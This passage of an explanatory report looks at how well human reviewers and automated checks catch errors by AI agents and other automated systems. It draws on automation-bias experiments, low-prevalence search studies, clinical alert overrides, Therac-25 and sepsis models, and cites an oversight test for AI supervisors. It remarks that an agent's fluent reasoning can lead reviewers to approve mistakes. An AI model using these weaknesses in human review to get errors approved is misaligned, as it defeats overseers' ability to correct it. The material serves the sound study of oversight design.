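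The same reasoning gives little reason to wait when an action is reversible. The shop can pay for the kettle today and reverse the credit tomorrow, so paying does not rule out the other choice.

The result depends on new information arriving. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. In the example, an hour's pause without the drone leaves the commander with the same odds and the same 2 units. A human approval step that shows the reviewer only what the agent has already considered likewise delays the action without adding facts. The reviewer may still catch a mistake in the agent's reasoning, but the pause has no option value beyond that.

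Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed information comes with time whether or not anyone acts. The argument for waiting weakens where the only way to learn is to act. Other exceptions arise when the choice is how much to do instead of whether to do it, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for delay holds more widely than economists had generally recognised.

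### When waiting is irreversible too

The example assumed that the commander lost nothing by waiting an hour. In practice, the enemy might move half the weapons during that hour, which would cut the value of waiting from 8 units to 4, still better than striking at once. If the weapons were about to be fired at a town, waiting could be the worst choice. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that investors should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

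Deferring can itself cause irreparable harm, as when an infection goes untreated or an incoming missile is not intercepted. The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that builds up while governments wait for better science is also irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Refusing to act is therefore not automatically safe. Littlewood and Strigini report that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects a crew from the enemy is also more likely to contain faults.

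How sure someone should be before acting depends on both losses. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong. Acting has an expected loss of p times the cost of a wrong action. Holding back has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the cost of failing to act when action was needed. The two are equal when p is the cost of wrongly holding back divided by the sum of both costs. With each cost set at either 1 or 100, the highest acceptable chance of error is:

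| | Wrongly holding back costs 1 | Wrongly holding back costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **A wrong action costs 1** | 50% (a small refund) | 99% (antibiotics for an infection that may be deadly) |
| **A wrong action costs 100** | 1% (striking a building that will still be there tomorrow) | 50% (firing at an aircraft that may be an incoming missile) |

The refund and the missile decisions have the same threshold because it depends only on the ratio of the losses. But a wrong guess does the shop little harm, while either error by the air defence crew is a catastrophe. Changing how cautious the crew is lowers the risk of one fatal error and raises the risk of the other. The crew needs better information before the deadline, or a way to make one of the losses smaller, such as moving people into shelters.

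The same calculation applies to how strict an automatic check should be. In the example with 10,000 actions, Anthropic's first-stage classifier alone would let through about 7 wrong actions instead of 17, but would block about 800 more sound ones, or roughly 77 needless blocks for each extra error caught. If the company could have undone 95 percent of those errors, the figure rises to about 1,540 needless blocks for each lasting error prevented. Where an error can kill, 77 needless blocks may be justified to prevent one, provided that none of the blocked actions was itself urgent.

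Designers of oversight tests have begun to count both missed errors and needless interventions. *ReplayRCA* (2026) puts an AI supervisor in charge of an agent in a simulated back office and pauses the agent before every irreversible action. The supervisor may let the action proceed or, once in each run, replace it with another. Under its instructions, it loses credit both for letting a mistake through and for disrupting work that would have succeeded.

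IMDA's default is to refuse an action when no reviewer can be reached. This works for a $600 refund because the customer can wait until morning. If an air defence officer failed to answer in time, the same default would let an incoming missile through, while a default of firing would shoot down an airliner misidentified as a missile.

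## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

Psychologists have measured the share of a machine's errors that people miss, which the business figures leave out. They started long before AI agents existed, studying plant operators, pilots and students at simulated controls. Miss rates ranged from a few percent to well over half, depending largely on how often the machine erred and whether the person looked at anything besides its advice.

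### The job that automation leaves behind

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation*, by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London. It describes how designers automate an industrial process because they think its human operator is slow and unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate. Those tasks are mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

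Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace the operator's monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.

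Taking over in an emergency is even harder. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but someone who must step in within seconds doesn't have that time. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

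An approval request solves the first problem, since the reviewer then knows when to look. But another of Bainbridge's objections also applies to approvals. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person checking it has no better standard to compare it with and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. A shop supervisor can check a $600 refund because she could have worked it out herself. An officer who receives a target derived from more sensor data than anyone could read is much less able to check it.

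Bainbridge argued from earlier research and industrial practice and ran no experiment of her own, so her paper gives no miss rate for reviewers.

### Missed warnings and wrong advice

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois, Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and their colleagues studied automation bias and distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as when targeting software fails to mark a building as a school and the officer doesn't notice. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when the software recommends striking the school and the officer approves.

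*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the main experiment, which she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half had a computerised aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid made mistakes and that their instruments never did.

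Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). When the aid gave wrong directions, students followed an average of 3.92 out of six (65 percent), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, handling an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid alone would have got 88 right. The students corrected about 5.6 of its 12 errors, missing 53 percent, but mishandled about five of the 88 events it had got right. Their checking therefore added less than one correct event per hundred.

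The participants were students earning course credit, with a joystick to distract them and nothing at stake. On average they estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 percent, below the actual 94 percent, so their errors did not come from thinking it was infallible.

Skitka ran further experiments to find out why people follow bad advice. In one, 70 students read about a pilot whose computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other is failing. The students learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. Most followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka infers that the students in the simulator had not looked at the gauges, rather than weighing them against the computer and preferring the computer.

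If that is right, a reviewer might do much better with an approval screen that shows the contrary evidence beside the recommendation and how far to trust each. The evidence for this is thin, because answering a question on paper is easier than flying. The remedy also works only if somebody has contrary evidence to display. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" suggests a fault in the person's attitude, so organisations respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

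### Experience, training and a second reviewer

Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots trained on computerised cockpits, using airline-type automation in situations that allowed errors of both omission and commission. Some pilots later remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. A reviewer's own account of what she checked is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

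Skitka also tested the obvious remedies on 144 students. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with the co-pilot helping to monitor while doing multiplication problems. Some saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. In training, some learned that they must verify each instruction, and others learned about automation bias and how to avoid it.

Neither the second person nor the prompt made a significant difference to either kind of error. Telling people that they must verify didn't significantly help either. Teaching them about automation bias was the only measure that helped, and it reduced only errors of commission. Students taught about it still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions (43 percent), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

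The co-pilots had arithmetic to do, which may have kept them from helping much. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA experiment in which professional two-person crews also showed automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison. Two reviewers who receive the same recommendation may also both follow it, each assuming the other has checked it.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, reached a similar view. It found automation bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result is compatible with that if "prevent" means eliminate. An air force that could cut its officers' commission errors by a third through training should do so, but it still could not rely on them as the last safeguard.

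### When errors are rare

In Skitka's main experiment, the aid was wrong 12 times in 100. A company is unlikely to deploy an agent that errs so often, but a more accurate agent is hard to review for a different reason. People searching for something that rarely appears tend to miss it when it does, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in 2005 by having observers look for target objects in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. The observers missed far more targets when only 1 percent of the pictures contained one than when half did. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation that when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up searching sooner. People usually raise fewer false alarms as they miss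 more targets.

Some of those misses may happen because people press the wrong key when they answer too fast. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for tools among toys, birds and other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Many knew at once that they had answered too fast, and corrections removed most of the effect of rarity. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explains missed tumours, since radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and the participants took under three seconds.

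*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this on radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a 14-radiologist hospital practice. About 1 percent of the cases the practice read during that time contained cancer. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 test cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study.

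| Experiment | Who searched | Misses when half the cases had a target | Misses when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | Laboratory observers | 7% | 30% (1 in 100) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Young adults | 10% | 31% (1 in 50) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | Young adults | 4% | 10% (1 in 50) |
| Evans and colleagues | Radiologists | 12% | 30% (about 1 in 100) |

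The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers during ordinary work, but all six later readers found seven of those 15, so those seven were evidently visible. The comparison is imperfect because the two readings differed in setting and in how common cancer was. But if anything, one would expect people to try harder for real patients than for a study, and they missed two and a half times as many cancers in ordinary work as in the study.

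Not every experiment finds that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. In *Hip fracture or not*, specialists became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while doctors from other fields became more inclined to report one. On balance, the evidence still supports the effect for hard searches by people who know the job. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are both susceptible.

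People can also miss a rare kind of target when other kinds are common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-screening app whose players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who regularly catches an agent's routine mistakes might miss an unfamiliar one.

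### Why a better agent can have a worse reviewer

Fleck and Mitroff's participants who could not correct themselves missed 19 percent of targets when one picture in ten contained one, and 31 percent when one in fifty did. Suppose reviewers of an agent's proposals miss errors at the same rates. If the agent proposes 10,000 actions and 1,000 are wrong, the reviewers would miss 190 errors. If engineers improve the agent until only 200 are wrong, the reviewers would miss 62, compared with 38 if their miss rate had stayed at 19 percent.

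The better agent is still safer. It makes a fifth as many errors, and about a third as many take effect. A reviewer who starts by missing 19 percent of errors can become only about five times worse, because nobody can miss more than 100 percent. An agent that errs a tenth as often will therefore do less harm than before even if the reviewer stops reading, as long as nobody gives the agent more or deadlier work. But the reviewer contributes less, and any miss rate measured on the old agent is out of date.

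Tests of human review have a related flaw. An organisation that needs to measure a miss rate quickly will want to plant many errors, perhaps in half the cases, but people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. If the hospital had judged its radiologists by the session in which half the mammograms showed cancer, it would have expected them to miss 12 percent of cancers in ordinary work, when they actually missed 30 percent. A realistic test has to keep errors rare, which makes it long and expensive.

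Remedies for the low-prevalence effect have a mixed record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people detect rare ones, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. For people checking an agent's work, the equivalent of a burst would be a short drill with many planted errors before each shift. More false alarms would be acceptable where blocking an action needlessly does little harm.

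### Do higher stakes make people more careful?

One objection to these findings is that people approving a strike would take more care than students pressing a button for course credit, and some experiments support it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors of omission and commission than others. Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried different rewards than when all carried the same reward, although a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

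Mosier and colleagues tried the same kind of intervention with professional pilots, varying how accountable they were for their performance, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. The two studies' results probably differ because pilots already feel answerable for an aircraft, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. The same may be true of military officers.

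Skitka's written scenarios, again given to students, varied the stakes directly. In the engine-fire scenario, students chose the same way whether an airport was near or far. In another, 69 students decided whether to stop a car that might be overheating. They leaned towards stopping in a safe neighbourhood and had no clear preference in a dangerous one. In a third, 61 students acted as supervisors of a nuclear reactor. They favoured shutting it down whenever either the computer or the gauges indicated trouble, and more strongly when overheating could release radioactivity.

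So the stakes affected which mistake the students preferred to risk, but did not make them better at telling which source was right. Where one option is clearly safer, such as shutting down a reactor, a preference for it prevents disasters. In the engine-fire scenario, both options could be fatal, and the stakes made no difference. An air defence crew that can't tell whether it is looking at a missile or an airliner is in a situation more like the engine fire than the reactor, because either mistake could be fatal.

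The mammogram study is probably the best evidence of how people perform when the stakes are real, because the radiologists believed they were reading actual patients' scans. They still missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers.

Careful review also takes undivided attention and time. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency sets in when several tasks compete for people's attention. The students in Skitka's simulator had several tasks at once, so someone who only reviews might miss fewer errors. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people had been answering about a quarter of a second faster just before a miss than just before a success. Slowing people down doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because miss rates stayed fairly high when Wolfe's group penalised fast responses.

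*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, lists cases in which live supervision may not be feasible. An incoming weapon may require too fast a response, one person may have too many systems to supervise, or the information may be too complex to follow. Boardman and McNeish think people may then have to exercise control beforehand, by setting limits on what the system may do. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how well that works.

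### Is a person with AI better than either alone?

Reviewing a machine's work is one of several ways to combine a person with a machine. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising.

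Combining people with an AI tended to help when the people outperformed the AI to begin with, and to hurt when the AI was better. This fits Bainbridge's worry about asking people to check a machine that surpasses them. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine may have trouble telling its good decisions from its bad ones, and can overrule either.

However, average accuracy is the wrong measure for a lethal action. A reviewer who blocks ten sound strikes and one on a school lowers the combined accuracy of person and machine but may save a hundred children. The meta-analysis is good evidence that a person does not always improve a machine's decisions, but it does not show whether a person with a veto prevents the worst ones.

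In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a hypothetical military scenario, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A brief introduction to AI could therefore be worse than none if it replaces suspicion with unearned trust. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for soldiers who train with a particular system and have seen it fail.

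Skitka's aid gave only an instruction, but an agent built on a language model can also give reasons and point to its evidence. This could help reviewers by prompting them to look at the evidence. It could also mislead them, because the agent can write a fluent argument for a mistake, and human reviewers, unlike Anthropic's approval classifier, usually see that argument.

### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

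*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, for the kinds of reasons that these experiments document. He also argues that the policies let a government adopt an algorithm it might otherwise have rejected as too unreliable, on the ground that an official will check the output. The official then gets the blame for errors that she had little chance of catching.

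Military researchers Boardman and McNeish call the same danger "nominal human control", in which somebody is present mainly to satisfy a policy but lacks the time, understanding or power to affect the outcome.

A poor reviewer may still be much better than none. Skitka's students caught almost half of the aid's errors, and without a reviewer those would have gone through too. The experiments also show that reviewers do better under certain conditions, such as when evidence contradicting the aid is easy to see. On this view, a policy should specify those conditions instead of giving up on review.

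Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before it goes ahead. He does not propose simply removing people, so there is less disagreement than there first appears to be. The reply is a good reason to keep reviewers, but it doesn't answer the charge that their presence encourages uses that would otherwise look too dangerous. A reviewer who catches half of an agent's errors halves the harm. But if commanders then approve twice as many strikes because an officer checks each one, as many people die by mistake as would have died in the original number of strikes with no review.

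## What happened when hospitals relied on alerts and clinician review?

Hospitals have used versions of the business controls for decades, in work where mistakes can kill. Software warns a doctor who orders a risky drug, and the doctor decides whether to go ahead. Some systems block the order, which is a form of permission limit. Hospitals also record which patients die, so researchers can sometimes measure how a control affects deaths as well as what staff click.

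### Warnings that doctors dismiss

When a doctor enters a prescription on a computer, the software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and warns of any conflict. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning, often by picking a reason from a list. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of warnings.

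A high override rate doesn't by itself show harm, because many warnings are irrelevant. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors went back through patients' records and judged whether the overrides had been appropriate. Their answers ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent, depending heavily on the type of warning:

| Warning about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| An allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
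| Two drugs that interact | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| The dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risks for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Each study used its own criteria for judging overrides, which probably explains some of the spread in their results. Doctors had good reason to override most allergy warnings, for example because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Overrides of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys are more worrying. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78.2 percent of these warnings and only 29.4 percent of a sample of those overrides were appropriate.

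Those two figures give a rough miss rate. If the sample is typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 55 of every 100 kidney warnings and heeded about 22. Even if all 22 mattered, doctors missed 55 of the 77 warnings that mattered, or about 72 percent. For drug interactions, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that doctors accepted 40 percent of warnings and that 68.2 percent of the sampled overrides were appropriate. The same calculation gives a miss rate of at least 32 percent, though the sample came from the doctors who overrode most often.

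Doctors may stop reading warnings because so few of them matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 warnings about 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and only 7.3 percent were clinically relevant. In the kidney study, the 40 prescribers who saw the most warnings overrode 90.5 percent of them, compared with 70 percent for the other prescribers. Alert fatigue could explain the difference, but those 40 may also have had patients whose warnings were less useful.

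One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding an alert was "will monitor", meaning they would give the drug, watch the patient's blood tests and stop if something went wrong. This is sensible when harm develops slowly enough to reverse, so some of these overrides were safe only because the doctor could still correct the mistake. Only five of the 23 studies examined whether inappropriate overrides led to more drug injuries, and all five reported that they did.

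### Blocking the order

If doctors ignore warnings, a hospital can stop them from proceeding. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. They chose warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because taking the two together can cause dangerous bleeding. They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals either to usual practice or to a "nearly hard stop", which blocked orders for the combination unless the clinician took extra steps.

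Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2 percent of the blocks, compared with after 13.5 percent of the alerts in the other group. But Penn Medicine reported that the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. Penn Medicine said none of the four came to harm, while Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quoted Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people".

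The block appeared 194 times, and clinicians dropped the order 111 times. At the other group's rate, they would have dropped it about 26 times, so the block prevented roughly 85 orders that would otherwise have gone through. It also caused four delays, or one for every 21 of those orders. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 orders would have caused serious bleeding, which the trial did not establish.

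### When software replaced the interlock

The Therac-25 accidents are the best-known case of a hospital machine that lost a physical safeguard. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated patients either with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, physical devices that prevented this regardless of what the software did. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients in the United States and Canada received massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result.

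Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published an investigation of the accidents in 1993. In one, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software failed to register a correction made during that time. The machine fired, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to frequent, harmless faults and pressed a key to proceed, so the machine fired again. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use. Within days it fatally overdosed another patient.

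The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but it blew fuses and harmed nobody because the interlocks stopped the beam. Years of safe operation therefore showed that the software and interlocks were safe together, but little about whether the software was safe alone. AECL's safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, which no feasible amount of testing could have supported.

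Strom's block and the Therac-20's interlock were both set in advance to prevent an action, but only the block delayed treatment that somebody needed. A few patients need both warfarin and the antibiotic immediately. No patient ever needs the strong beam without the target, so an interlock that works as intended doesn't withhold needed treatment. A fixed limit is safest where the forbidden state is always wrong and a sensor can detect it.

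### A system that delayed treatment

Computerised ordering can also change how a hospital works in ways that matter more than the system's warnings. Han and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children, many of them critically ill, who were transferred from other hospitals to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh before and after it introduced computerised ordering over six days. Before the change, 39 of 1,394 children (2.8 percent) died. In the five months afterwards, 36 of 548 (6.6 percent) died. After adjusting for how ill the children were, Han and colleagues estimated that the odds of death had more than tripled.

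They suggested several reasons. Staff had previously written orders while a child was still on the way, but with the new system they could not enter any until the child had arrived and been registered. Entering an order took a minute or two instead of a few seconds, which kept doctors and nurses at a screen and away from the bed. The system recorded orders as designed, but it was slow in cases where minutes counted.

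Mortality did not rise at two other hospitals. Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) studied the same company's system in a Seattle children's hospital, where mortality in intensive care was 4.2 percent in the 13 months before and 3.5 percent in the 13 months after, a difference that could easily be chance. Longhurst and colleagues (2010) reported a 20 percent fall in deaths across a Stanford children's hospital. All three studies compared a hospital with its own past, so other changes may account for some of each result. Still, the contrast between Pittsburgh and Seattle suggests that the way a hospital introduces a system can matter as much as the software. The Seattle hospital had prepared sets of orders for intensive care, which saved staff time at the screen.

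### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It is hard to recognise early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with 4 percent higher mortality. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to a large share of American hospitals, offered a model that scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

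In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

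The Epic Sepsis Model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays in which sepsis occurred, or 67 percent, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. It still sent alerts for 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already noticed many of the cases it caught. Patients whom the model flagged and a clinician had missed made up only 7 percent of the sepsis cases, Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported.

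The move to a new hospital explains only part of the gap between the tool's results in its developer's tests and its poor results elsewhere. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two other reasons. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model so learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical use. Epic's figures would have misled a hospital that relied on them even if its patients had been identical to those in the developer's test.

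### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital tunes on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still had the first.

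To compare the sites, the researchers set the alarm at each one to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases and miss 40 percent. That required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital can't copy another's setting, even for the same product. At these settings, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

The true miss rate was higher, because the study left out some sepsis cases. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so on Epic's advice the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they were counted as missed, the alarm would have caught only about 42 percent of cases there in time.

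Most alerts were wrong even at the site where the model performed best. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, about 180 of every 10,000 visits in the test involved sepsis, and the alarm caught 108 of them. It gave false alarms on only 4 percent of the other 9,820 visits, but that is about 390 visits, so only about one in five flagged patients had sepsis. The same thing will happen with any check for something rare, including a check for an agent's errors.

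The model also looks better when researchers evaluate it by patient than by alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version and found an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay but 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-stay figure measures how well the model identifies patients who are at risk at some point, but the per-prediction figure is more useful to a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours.

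### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

These accuracy figures don't measure whether patients survive. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) compared deaths with and without an alert in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. The alert used a simple bedside score based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness. At first it ran without being shown to staff. Then, every two months, five more wards, in random order, began showing it to staff, until all 45 did.

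Among 60,055 patients, those in wards with visible alerts were about 15 percent less likely to die in hospital within 90 days, after adjustment. Staff who saw an alert were also more likely to test the patient's blood for lactate, a sign of sepsis, and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. This is good evidence because the silent period shows what staff did for similar patients when nobody saw the software's alerts. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* objects that the paper never discussed whether the reduction was large enough to matter clinically, and that its conclusion didn't mention that the study counted only deaths in hospital.

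Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used records of 718,000 English patients and found that deaths fell after three hospital groups introduced sepsis screening. But deaths had already been falling, and after adjustment for that trend the reduction was significant in only two of the groups. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised trials in which sepsis alerts sped up treatment. In one, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3.

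Wong and colleagues report that the bedside score used in the Saudi trial predicts sepsis less well than the second version of Epic's model, but they did not measure whether Epic's model affected deaths. The randomised Saudi trial showed fewer deaths with the bedside score. How staff respond can make a mediocre alert useful or an accurate one useless, so a hospital needs to test the alert together with the people who receive it.

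Sepsis alerts can also be wrong most of the time and still do good, because they only prompt staff to look at a patient. A false alarm usually leads to an unneeded blood test or takes some of a nurse's time. If the software misses a case, the patient gets the care they would have had anyway, provided that staff don't take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. Approval requests lack this advantage, because when an agent proposes an irreversible action, someone has to catch its mistakes.

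### Radiologists with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists catch an AI's mistakes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer and showed them ratings supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had made up the ratings and deliberately made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

When the supposed AI was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time, and very experienced ones 82 percent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20 and 46 percent. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists were then wrong more than half the time. They all had the mammogram in front of them, so they had the evidence they needed to disagree.

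The experiment probably overstates the danger to patients. A radiologist who picks the wrong rating has not necessarily missed a cancer, because neighbouring ratings can lead to the same follow-up, and no patient's care depended on the answer. An AI system that was wrong 30 percent of the time would also be a poor product. Dratsch and colleagues measured how far people follow bad advice, but a hospital also needs to know how often its system gives bad advice and how much its good advice helps.

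### A trial with 106,000 women

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that measured the combined effect of AI and radiologist review. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

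Screening with AI missed 19.5 percent of cancers, compared with 26.2 percent without it. The false-alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

A cancer that screening misses usually stays unknown until it causes symptoms or shows up at the next screening, so Gommers and colleagues had to wait before they could calculate a miss rate. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and the data ruled out any increase above 18 percent.

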